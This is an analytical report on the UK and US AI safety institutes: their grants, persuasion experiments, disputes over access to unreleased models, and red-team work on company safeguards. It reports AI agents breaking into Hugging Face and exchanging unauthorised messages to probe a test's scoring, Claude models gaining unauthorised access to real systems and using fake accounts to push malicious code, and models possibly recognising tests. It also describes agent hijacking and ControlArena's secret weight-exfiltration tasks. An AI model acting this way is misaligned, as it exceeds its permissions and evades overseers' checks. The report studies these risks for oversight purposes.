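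A more ordinary conflict of interest arises because the field is small. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, sits on the fund's advisory board, and one of the first grants went to LawZero, the non-profit he founded. LawZero is building a "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The UK AI Security Institute says the advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, and reviewers assessed the individual bids, so Bengio may have had no part in the decision on LawZero's. Sydney Levine, a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, is also an adviser.

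It is too early to judge the results of grants awarded in February 2026, and the fund may not last long enough to build on them. An economist who has spent a year learning about alignment, for example, will need another grant to stay in the field. Ministers promised a second round for summer 2026 in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, the UK AI Security Institute had closed applications and, on its *The Alignment Project* page, called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

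### The persuasion experiments

Between December 2024 and May 2026, the institute's staff and university colleagues ran a series of experiments on whether AI can change people's political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the first set, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models. The experiments covered 707 issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model told to argue for it, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, in percentage points.

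The researchers studied what makes a model persuasive. Size helped a little, with a model trained using ten times as much computing power being about 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but trained differently after their initial training, were 3.5 points apart. Telling the model about the participant, which many people fear as a tool of manipulation, added less than half a point on average. Telling it to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade.

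The team also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would shift a person's views most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A political campaign or a foreign propagandist could therefore build a highly persuasive chatbot from a freely available model, whatever safeguards OpenAI puts on its own products.

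Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' 466,769 factual claims accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The number of claims mattered more for persuasion than whether they were false. Falsehoods don't seem to have helped, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more convincing.

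That left open whether a model could persuade people better than a skilled person could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, covers four further experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Participants were not told whether their partner was human. The control group in these experiments chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

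| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7–9.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1–7.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3–7.5 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1–6.1 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5–5.7 |

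All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues by vote, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them had two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI that had beaten them, and saw what it would have written in their place. They used more facts afterwards, but their gain of one point was too small to distinguish from chance. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

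The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, it tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This fits the 2025 trial's explanation that models persuade by making many claims.

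*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, tested whether AI could get people to act, which is harder than changing their ratings on a screen. It used eight real British petitions and counted only participants who completed every step of signing. It found sizeable effects, although the information-heavy style that worked best on opinions worked less well on actions. In the last experiment of the June preprint, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers each tried to get participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised giving by 6.6 pence per person and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

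In September 2026 the researchers went back to the participants and found that most of the effect had gone. Among those who answered again about the political issues, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on new donations. One long chat is therefore unlikely to decide an election, but nobody has tested the effect of a year of daily chats.

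The participants were also paid volunteers who typed to a stranger about politics for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do unprompted. Canvassers usually work face to face, but here they couldn't use their voices or facial expressions. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, so the canvassers couldn't use prepared answers. Hackenburg and colleagues published their data, but the institute's policy stops them from sharing most of the transcripts, which contain personal details and could help someone train a more persuasive model, so other researchers can check the statistics more easily than the conversations.

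Even with those limits, this is original science. The researchers compared several companies' products on equal terms and reported results unfavorable to some of them, such as GPT-4.5 making more false claims than the much older GPT-3.5. The findings also bear on debate as a training method. Participants were almost unable to notice falsehoods, since whether they felt lied to had almost no relation to the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong. A judge in a debate would at least hear an opponent point out the errors, which nobody did here, but the institute's own evidence suggests the judge is a weak part of the plan.

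### What pooled testing reveals

For its first two years, the UK AI Security Institute shared its test results mainly with other parts of government and the AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report, published in December 2025, was its first public attempt to bring those results together. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists the report's subjects as including hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomy, safeguards and influence on people.

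AISI can measure progress across the whole industry because it gets models from several developers and gives them the same tasks. A company can test its own models thoroughly and its rivals' products once they are on sale, but it has no obvious way to get a rival's unreleased model or a version without safeguards. AISI found that models completed half of apprentice-level hacking tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. A single company might have mistaken such a rise for its own success, or missed it if its own models fell behind that year.

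The institute's estimate of how far open-weight models lag also depends on testing many developers' models. The report presents aggregated results, as techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes, so it is less useful to a hospital choosing between two suppliers. Outsiders also have to trust that the sample is fair. If the company with the strongest model stopped supplying it, the line on the chart would flatten even though the technology had not slowed. The institute has since updated some of the findings separately, including a faster estimated rate of progress in hacking.

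### Guidance from the US centre

The US centre's research is closer to NIST's traditional work of telling industry how to measure things. In July 2024 it issued draft guidance for developers on managing the risk that people will misuse their models. In January 2025 it published work on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Staff can write guidance without seeing any company's model, and can study hijacking on products already on sale.

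Guidance like this can spread expertise at little cost, and it becomes more influential if government buyers or courts come to treat it as normal good practice. In the meantime, its influence is hard to trace because developers can follow or ignore the centre's advice without telling anyone, whereas Apollo announced that it was adopting Inspect and gave its reasons. The centre's work with Microsoft on shared datasets and procedures should be easier to follow up if the two publish it, but unlike the earlier drafts, it will depend on a company from the start.

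### Whether alignment research needs the newest models

The table sorts the main outputs by the least access that each one seems to have needed.

| Output | Access needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case sketch on debate | None | An argument about how training would have to work |
| Grants for economics and mathematical models | None, at least for the theory | Researchers can do it on paper |
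| US draft guidance on misuse | None | Advice to developers |
| Inspect | Public interface | Anyone with a paid connection can run it |
| June 2026 persuasion preprint | Public interface | It used commercial models |
| 2025 persuasion trial | Public interface and open weights | It retrained open models and compared them with commercial ones |
| Trends Report | Company cooperation for part of the data | It draws on tests that needed special access |
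| Research with Google DeepMind on reasoning records | Company cooperation | The company shares its models, data and ideas |

Most of these outputs didn't require cooperation from a frontier company. This is good evidence that the UK institute can produce its own knowledge, though it may also have chosen questions it could answer without such help. The table can't show research that staff gave up on because a company would not share a model.

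OpenAI claims that frontier companies are uniquely placed to do alignment research that requires the newest models and a lot of computing power. The claim serves its own interests, but OpenAI also concedes that the companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes the underlying disagreement. One view is that behaviours such as deception appear only in very capable models, so the important work happens in the companies shortly before or after a release. The other is that theory, time and models well behind the frontier are enough, and that academics will make many of the discoveries years later.

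The 2025 persuasion trial gives some support to the second view. The researchers could isolate the effect of size in the older, open-weight models because they could retrain them all in the same way. They couldn't do this with the closed models, whose training differed in ways they couldn't see, so the effect of size there was too uncertain to judge. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) goes further and finds closed models generally unsuitable for research that evaluates, compares or interprets models. That seems too strict, since the comparison with debaters worked without access to model weights. But the two versions of GPT-4o do show the danger of relying on a product's name.

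Some interpretability and alignment research can't be done through a public interface because it requires a model's parameters, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out. Reproducing the model's training also requires the data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the open-weight models whose parameters the institute can study. That delay is tolerable for many questions, but much less so if a dangerous behaviour first appears in a closed model that a company is already using for its own work.

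The need for new models could also grow, because they are becoming research tools as well as things to study. A paper by the institute's alignment team, summarised on Irving's page on the forum LessWrong, considers a plan in which AI agents write the code, run the experiments and design the evaluations for alignment research. If that plan works, a public researcher using last year's agent will fall behind a company researcher using this year's. *Model access for third parties* estimates that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and argues that equal access might help outside groups more than having ten times as many staff. The argument assumes that AI speeds up research at an ever-increasing rate, which may not happen. But even a modest speed-up would put the institute at a disadvantage, because its most independent work has so far relied on theory, open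 weights and products already on sale.

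## When companies gave, delayed or withheld access

The first dispute over access came before the UK institute had its present form. In May 2023 Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release. A few weeks later Sunak announced this as "early or priority access", without specifying what the companies would hand over. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that officials asked for model weights and the companies refused, on the grounds that if they gave their most valuable property to one government, others would want it too, including undemocratic ones. Officials realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, so they dropped the request and privately conceded that they should never have made it.

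Officials did get a useful concession from the companies, which agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to make individual testers identify themselves. The tests would run on the companies' own computers, where company staff could watch, and some researchers feared that a company might then adjust its model to pass. The testers also kept classified information out of the models by asking about harmless substitutes instead. Even the agreement on logs depends on trust, because an outsider would struggle to verify that a company keeps none.

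| Date | Model or material | Access | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Weights of leading models | Refused | Other governments would demand the same |
| By April 2024 | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta | Reportedly none for the UK before release | Anthropic called pre-release testing very difficult to implement |
| March 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | UK got it after release | Google called the release experimental |
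| May to August 2025 | OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Deep access for the UK before and after release | OpenAI said the work strengthened its products |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | UK tested it | Anthropic kept the model from the public because of hacking risks |
| 23 July 2026 | Anthropic's models | Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations, then resumed them | It was dealing with security incidents |
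| 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK did not get it before release | Nobody outside the US had access |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly withheld from the UK pending US tests | No reply to press questions |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | UK tested it | None reported |

### The complaints of April 2024

In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let the UK institute test a model before release; OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then arguably the most powerful model on the market, without leaving time for the institute to test it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Safety first?*, took the reports as a sign that voluntary agreements were weakening.

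Clark's answer is more reasonable than it sounds, because a developer may settle on the final version of a model only shortly before launch, leaving testers with either an unfinished model or very little time. But Google DeepMind had managed to give testers early access, and Amodei had agreed in person to do the same a year earlier.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, gave a more positive account. It described real engagement from the companies and one frontier model tested before deployment. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. TIME later reported that the institute had tested Gemini Ultra in an early pre-release test and found no significant new risks. One model in six months supports the critics' account more than the institute's. By October the institute had done "several" such tests, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier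 AI systems*, and by the end of the year both OpenAI and Anthropic had supplied a model before release.

Parliament passed no law in between. The bad press may have embarrassed the two companies into cooperating, or they may have needed those months to set up a process. The companies later corrected the failure described in the April reports, at least for some models. There is no similar public record of Meta doing so.

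### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had been the most cooperative company in 2024, but a year later it was the main target of complaints. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, a developer's description of a model and its safety tests. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said that the release was "experimental" and that a card would follow when the model was ready for production. Days earlier, Google had opened the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users.

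Fortune (2025) asked Google that month whether the British or American institute had tested the model, but got no answer. Google published a short model card 22 days after the release and a fuller one on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers without naming them. In July a member of Parliament asked the government whether Google had kept the promises it made in Seoul. The minister replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that the British institute was in discussion with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

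On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter of complaint that used a timeline compiled by the campaign group PauseAI. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. They also wanted it to name the government agencies and private evaluators that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

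Google denied breaking its commitments. A spokesperson said that its models went through rigorous safety checks, "including by UK AISI", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Google also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with the institute only after the March release. Anyone who read only the first statement would probably have assumed that the institute had tested the model before its release.

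The late access may not have broken the Seoul commitments, which do not clearly require companies to let governments test a model before release. But signatories also promised to explain whether and how governments took part in testing, and Google took five months to do so. The institute must have known the date it received the model, but the public learned it from Google.

A parliamentary question in January 2026 referred to the institute's pre-deployment access to Gemini 3, so Google seems to have gone back to its earlier practice. The letter may have influenced that decision, but Google had also been negotiating its December 2025 memorandum with the government.

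### Meta, xAI and the cases nobody reports

Less is known about Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Nolan found that Meta's model card for Llama 4 gave about as little detail as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the end of August 2025, xAI had not published a safety report for Grok 4, released in July. These gaps in publication don't prove that either company kept its model from the institutes. A government may have tested Grok 4 without anyone announcing it.

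In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The government replied that it "does not give a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 a minister told the Lords that the institute had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to Westminster Brief, but "engaged" could mean anything from a phone call to a month of testing. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta or xAI, as companies that had shared models with the institute before deployment.

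In the United States, xAI agreed to pre-release testing in May 2026. Tom's Hardware concluded in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that every major American frontier company was now taking part, but the five companies it counted did not include Meta.

Companies can also avoid a promise by deciding that it doesn't apply to a particular model. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Google's "experimental" label had a similar effect. If a developer decides what counts as a frontier model or a release, it may tell an official who complains about a missing model that no promise covered it.

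The public cases are a poor sample. Companies have much more reason to announce a successful collaboration than a refusal, and an institute that names a company for refusing may get less from it next time. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME when he was at the institute. Most of the refusals in the table became public through journalists, so they can't reliably be used to calculate a refusal rate. The true number could be much higher, and delays of a few days probably never become public.

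### What deep access achieved in 2025

The best evidence for voluntary cooperation came on 12 September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both described what the British and American testers had done for them. Both companies had given the testers far more than a finished model.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), British testers began examining its safeguards against biological misuse in May. OpenAI gave them prototype safeguards, models with some refusals removed and its internal policy guidance. It also let them read the reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse, and switched off some protections so they could examine others separately. The two teams met about once a week until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. When the testers found a weakness, OpenAI changed the system and the testers tried again.

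The British team submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded by fixing its products, changing how it enforced its policies and retraining some of its filters. By the end, the institute considered the whole system substantially stronger. The institute could still find general ways past the safeguards, but doing so now took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have spotted and banned a real attacker.

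The US centre tested OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites and software for a user. Early access helped its staff understand the design, and they kept testing after the release. They found two previously unknown security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access during a session and impersonate the user on other websites. The staff first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws harmless, but they later developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

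Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that detect attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that testers received models at every level of protection, from none to full, along with details of the system's design, lists of known weaknesses and direct access to the filters' scores. The teams were in daily contact at critical times. One of the institutes' findings led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards rather than patch a single fault, and others led to better detection of disguised requests.

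These findings are stronger evidence of public expertise than the tests of Mythos Preview or Zero Energy, which mostly confirmed what a company already believed. Here government staff found faults the developers had missed, and the developers changed products that millions of people use. The British team found faults in OpenAI's biological safeguards even though OpenAI had already put more than 5,000 hours of other testing into them.

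The work also shows how much that expertise depended on the companies' help. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures the British testers found would have been much harder to find without inside information. With only the public product, the same people would probably have found less, and more slowly. Irving had similarly said in January of that year that, with the access the institute then had, some safety experiments were possible only inside the companies.

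Most of the public detail about the faults comes from the companies whose products had them. The AI Security Institute and NIST both welcomed the two companies' accounts and referred readers to the companies' websites. Neither company mentions a weakness that it knew about and chose not to fix. There may have been none, but readers cannot check, and the institutes' reports to the companies remain private.

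### Models that need no permission

The UK institute's Frontier AI Trends Report covers open-weight models partly because they show how abilities spread. Officials can test these models without most of the bargaining described above. They can ask a model classified questions without a company watching, and they can remove its refusals themselves. Meta's failure to supply a model before release in 2024 therefore mattered less once it published the weights, though testers still started later than they would have liked.

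The delay matters more if the test finds something dangerous. OpenAI could fix ChatGPT Agent for every customer at once, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so testing a model after its weights are published can warn defenders but not stop people from using it.

Weights also don't include the training data or show what problems a developer saw in earlier versions. Many of the British findings at OpenAI concerned monitoring and account enforcement, which are separate from the model. A government can't learn from the weights alone whether the company hosting a model notices misuse.

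In January 2025 the UK institute lacked the equipment and expertise, as well as the access, to search the weights of frontier models for hidden dangers, according to TIME. Irving said it would ask the companies for the weights again, "more intensely", if it needed them. The institute has since gained a great deal of computing power, and it can practise on open-weight models before it asks again.

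### Access in 2026

In April, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The New York Times. It published results six days after Anthropic announced the model. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the Lords in June that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model. That month, the US government imposed temporary export restrictions that cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

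Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models from 23 July and later resumed them. A week after the halt began, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The halt was a sensible precaution, but it showed that a company can stop outside testing whenever it judges this necessary, including when outsiders have most reason to test its models. The halt evidently did not take effect everywhere immediately, because the UK institute's agents, most of them running Mythos 5, began attacking real targets on 25 July.

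On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a small group of approved partners without first giving it to the UK institute. The Financial Times broke the story, and TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats its claim that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. The claim is wrong if the earlier reports about Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are accurate. This may instead have been the first time since pre-release testing of Anthropic's models became routine.

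Anthropic did not give the press a reason for withholding access. The UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a Commons committee that Anthropic had "made clear" at the time of the release that nobody outside the United States had access, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. That statement left open who had made the rule. Anthropic had said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked the company to hold the model back, but had no confirmation.

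The public could use Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model but stricter protections around hacking and biology, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere'ye kapıyı kapattı*. So the institute could have tested those protections like any other customer, but not the model's full ability. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but it also had no access to 5.1.

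Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with Britain until American officials had tested them. An unnamed US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. OpenAI had nevertheless given the UK institute GPT-6 Astra before its release at the start of September. Either American officials had finished testing Astra early enough to allow this, or Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1 was partly its own. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes Anthropic's decision to the American request. That is the simplest explanation, but neither company has confirmed it.

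Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos decision a "worrying precedent" and said the UK institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, an American-only test leaves out the better-staffed institute. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory.

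The US government reversed its position in October after British lobbying. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he was confident about future access but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites Bloomberg as reporting that Anthropic had never given the institute an explanation.

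The institute did regain access, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release in November. But Britain had lost early access to several leading models and regained it within about two months, with no change in its staff, methods or laws. During those weeks, the institute's expertise could not get it access to the models it most needed to test.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack

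Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. This was an obvious case for a public investigator because OpenAI's models had harmed another business and much of the evidence was on OpenAI's own computers.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August alongside outside reports from METR and Redwood Research, both private organisations. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to figure out how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers. METR studied the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, whereas the UK institute has had only partial access to the reasoning of some OpenAI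 models.

Neither public institute is known to have taken part. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), dated 4 September, a House of Commons committee was still asking Narayan for an update on the escape. The US centre kept a low profile on safety testing even as companies disclosed their models' part in cyberattacks, the Associated Press reported, and it had stopped publishing its research. It may have helped in private, particularly if the attack raised questions of national security. The UK institute used lessons from the summer's incidents to design its later test of GPT-6 Astra, but that is different from examining the evidence.

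OpenAI's choice of investigators is a little at odds with its own policy. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, through a stronger US centre. The centre has a few dozen specialists at most, and may have been unable to review 70,000 messages at short notice. METR did review them, and the public learned more from its report than from anything either government published about the attack. Britain's planned National Agentic Security Unit could do this work in future if companies let it see the records.

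### Private and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could watch a model develop over months, while the UK institute sometimes gets four days with a nearly finished one. They might also see internal documents and training decisions that public testers rarely see.

| | Public institutes | Private evaluators | Embedded evaluators |
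|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks them | Governments | Usually the company | The company, unless it agrees otherwise |
| Who can stop their work | Governments can close them, and companies can withhold models | The company can end access | The company can end the arrangement |
| Who controls publication | The institute and its government, within limits agreed with companies | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

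Private evaluators are in the weakest position in the first two rows. The Associated Press points out that companies can limit their access and drop their evaluations. A company can't dismiss a public institute's staff, though it can deny them models to test. An evaluator that depends on one company for most of its work also has more to lose from a harsh report than a civil servant does.

The public bodies have no clear advantage in publishing their findings. METR published what it had found about Hugging Face within seven weeks of the attack. The US centre has kept most of its evaluations private. The UK institute publishes far more, but for security and intellectual property reasons it often withholds results and information on whether companies acted on them. It was also slow to answer Parliament. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained on 7 September that its July request to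 meet the institute had not been confirmed until that week.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, an American civil rights and technology group, asked the Associated Press what role remains for government testers if companies are encouraged to hire their own evaluators. One answer is that a government can compare rival companies, use secret intelligence, and does not depend on any company for business. It could also choose and pay private evaluators itself, which would use their skills without giving the company influence over their appointment, though they would still need the company to grant them access.

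Private expertise is also concentrated in very few organisations. METR investigated OpenAI's agents and agreed to review the UK institute's July incident, and Anthropic planned to involve it in a review of its own. These choices reflect METR's reputation, but if METR has a blind spot, it could affect the reviews of two companies and the public body that tests them.

A disagreement between Anthropic and the UK institute shows where an embedded evaluator could help. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested after the July incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were in a test. An evaluator inside Anthropic could compare versions from different stages of training and see what had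 changed between them. But if the evaluator concluded that the models had merely recognised the test, Anthropic would have to accept an unwelcome finding from someone whose access it could end.

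## What the 2025 renamings changed

Ministers decide what an institute studies, although companies control much of what it can see. In 2025 the British and US governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Peter Kyle, then Britain's Technology Secretary, announced the AI Security Institute at a conference in Munich on 14 February. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June. If the institutes had stopped researching alignment or harms to society when they were renamed, governments would have lost expertise in those subjects however much access the companies gave.

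### What Kyle added and removed

The UK government set its institute's original remit in November 2023. Early tests would cover abilities that help people misuse AI, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, in which a system escapes or resists human supervision. Effects on society included biased outputs, discrimination, manipulation, privacy harms and damage to democracy. Rishi Sunak had promised that the institute would explore "all the risks", beginning with "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

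| Subject | Remit of November 2023 | Kyle's texts of February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Priority | Priority |
| Loss of control | Priority | Absent on 14 February, included on 24 February |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of a priority area | Removed |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Ruled out |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not listed | New criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office |
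| Defence | Help from the defence and security community | Partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory |
| Open models | In scope | A "leading role" in testing them |

In its press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government promised that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Dropping bias was a real change, because it had been one of the institute's listed priorities. Freedom of speech had never been listed, and the nearest subject was disinformation. Kyle nevertheless said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament, in a written statement headed AI Security Institute, that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". His account is inconsistent with the institute's founding remit,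 which included bias.

In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said his department would deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. But he didn't promise either programme access to unreleased models. An official who wanted to know whether a new model marked down job applicants with foreign-sounding names would probably have to wait until employers could already use it.

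The press release listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which are harms that people cause with AI. It did not mention loss of control, the possibility that a system might act against its operators. Kyle included that risk in both the letter and the parliamentary statement on 24 February, citing a warning in the International AI Safety Report that danger could come "from the models themselves". The institute was not giving up the subject, though someone who read only the launch announcement could reasonably have thought so.

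The new name also used "security" in an unfamiliar way. In 2023 the government had defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, such as the theft of a model's weights, and AI safety as understanding and preventing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. By those definitions, an AI Security Institute would have had a much smaller job, but Kyle meant protecting the country from the most serious risks of AI, which covered most of what the institute had previously called safety. The institute's staff also kept using the word "safety". In May 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* described them as the largest government team working on "AI safety and security research".

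The unannounced loss of a promised law probably mattered more than the change of name. In November 2024, the institute's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government intended to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards the "power and independence" it needed. Kyle did not mention the plan in the press release, the letter or the statement.

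### A year of British work on each side

The AI Security Institute's *Blog* gives a rough measure of what staff worked on. It had 23 posts in the year before the renaming and 33 in the year after. The table classifies the posts based on their titles and summaries.

| Main subject of post | 14 February 2024 to 13 February 2025 | 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, control and loss of control | 2 | 8 |
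| Influence on people and society | 2 | 5 |
| Crime, including child sexual abuse | 0 | 2 |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Other, such as test methods, safeguards and partnerships | 19 | 18 |
| Total | 23 | 33 |

This count gives a post about a conference the same weight as one about a year's research, and several posts could go in more than one row. It also leaves out the work the institute keeps private, including most of its work on chemistry and biology. But the trend on alignment would still be clear if a few posts were labeled differently.

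The UK institute planned alignment work before its renaming and expanded it afterwards. In February 2024, its plans for foundational research already included "novel approaches to AI alignment", as techUK (2024) reported. That August it announced work on safety cases for loss of control. In March 2025, a month after Kyle's speech, it was hiring scientists and engineers for separate Control and Alignment teams. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* said that after a year spent building tests, the institute would expand its work on reducing the risks. In July it launched the Alignment Project, its grant fund.

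Control is the study of how to prevent damage from an AI system that may be misaligned. A company might have a second model watch an agent's work, or limit which files the agent can open. To test such measures, the institute built ControlArena, a set of environments that imitate the code and computers inside an AI company. An agent gets an ordinary task, such as fixing some software, together with a secret one, such as copying the model's weights or sabotaging safety research. The researchers then measure whether the monitoring catches it. In the institute's example, a company that wants to show its agent won't leak sensitive information has to defend three claims:

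1. Its testers drew out the agent's full ability to steal data.
2. The protections work at least as well in real use as they did in the tests.
3. The company was cautious in estimating the real risk from the test results.

The Alignment team took on a harder problem, because the institute does not expect control to keep working as systems become more capable. The team's first aim was to find ways to guarantee that a system is honest. One approach is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a system will have some property if its training has run to completion. Researchers then need separate evidence that the training was completed. In its plan, the team also identified a weakness in debate, the training method in which two AI systems argue before a judge. A dishonest debater may quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute it. Even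 a method that made a system honest on average could fail, since one dishonest answer might cause a disaster.

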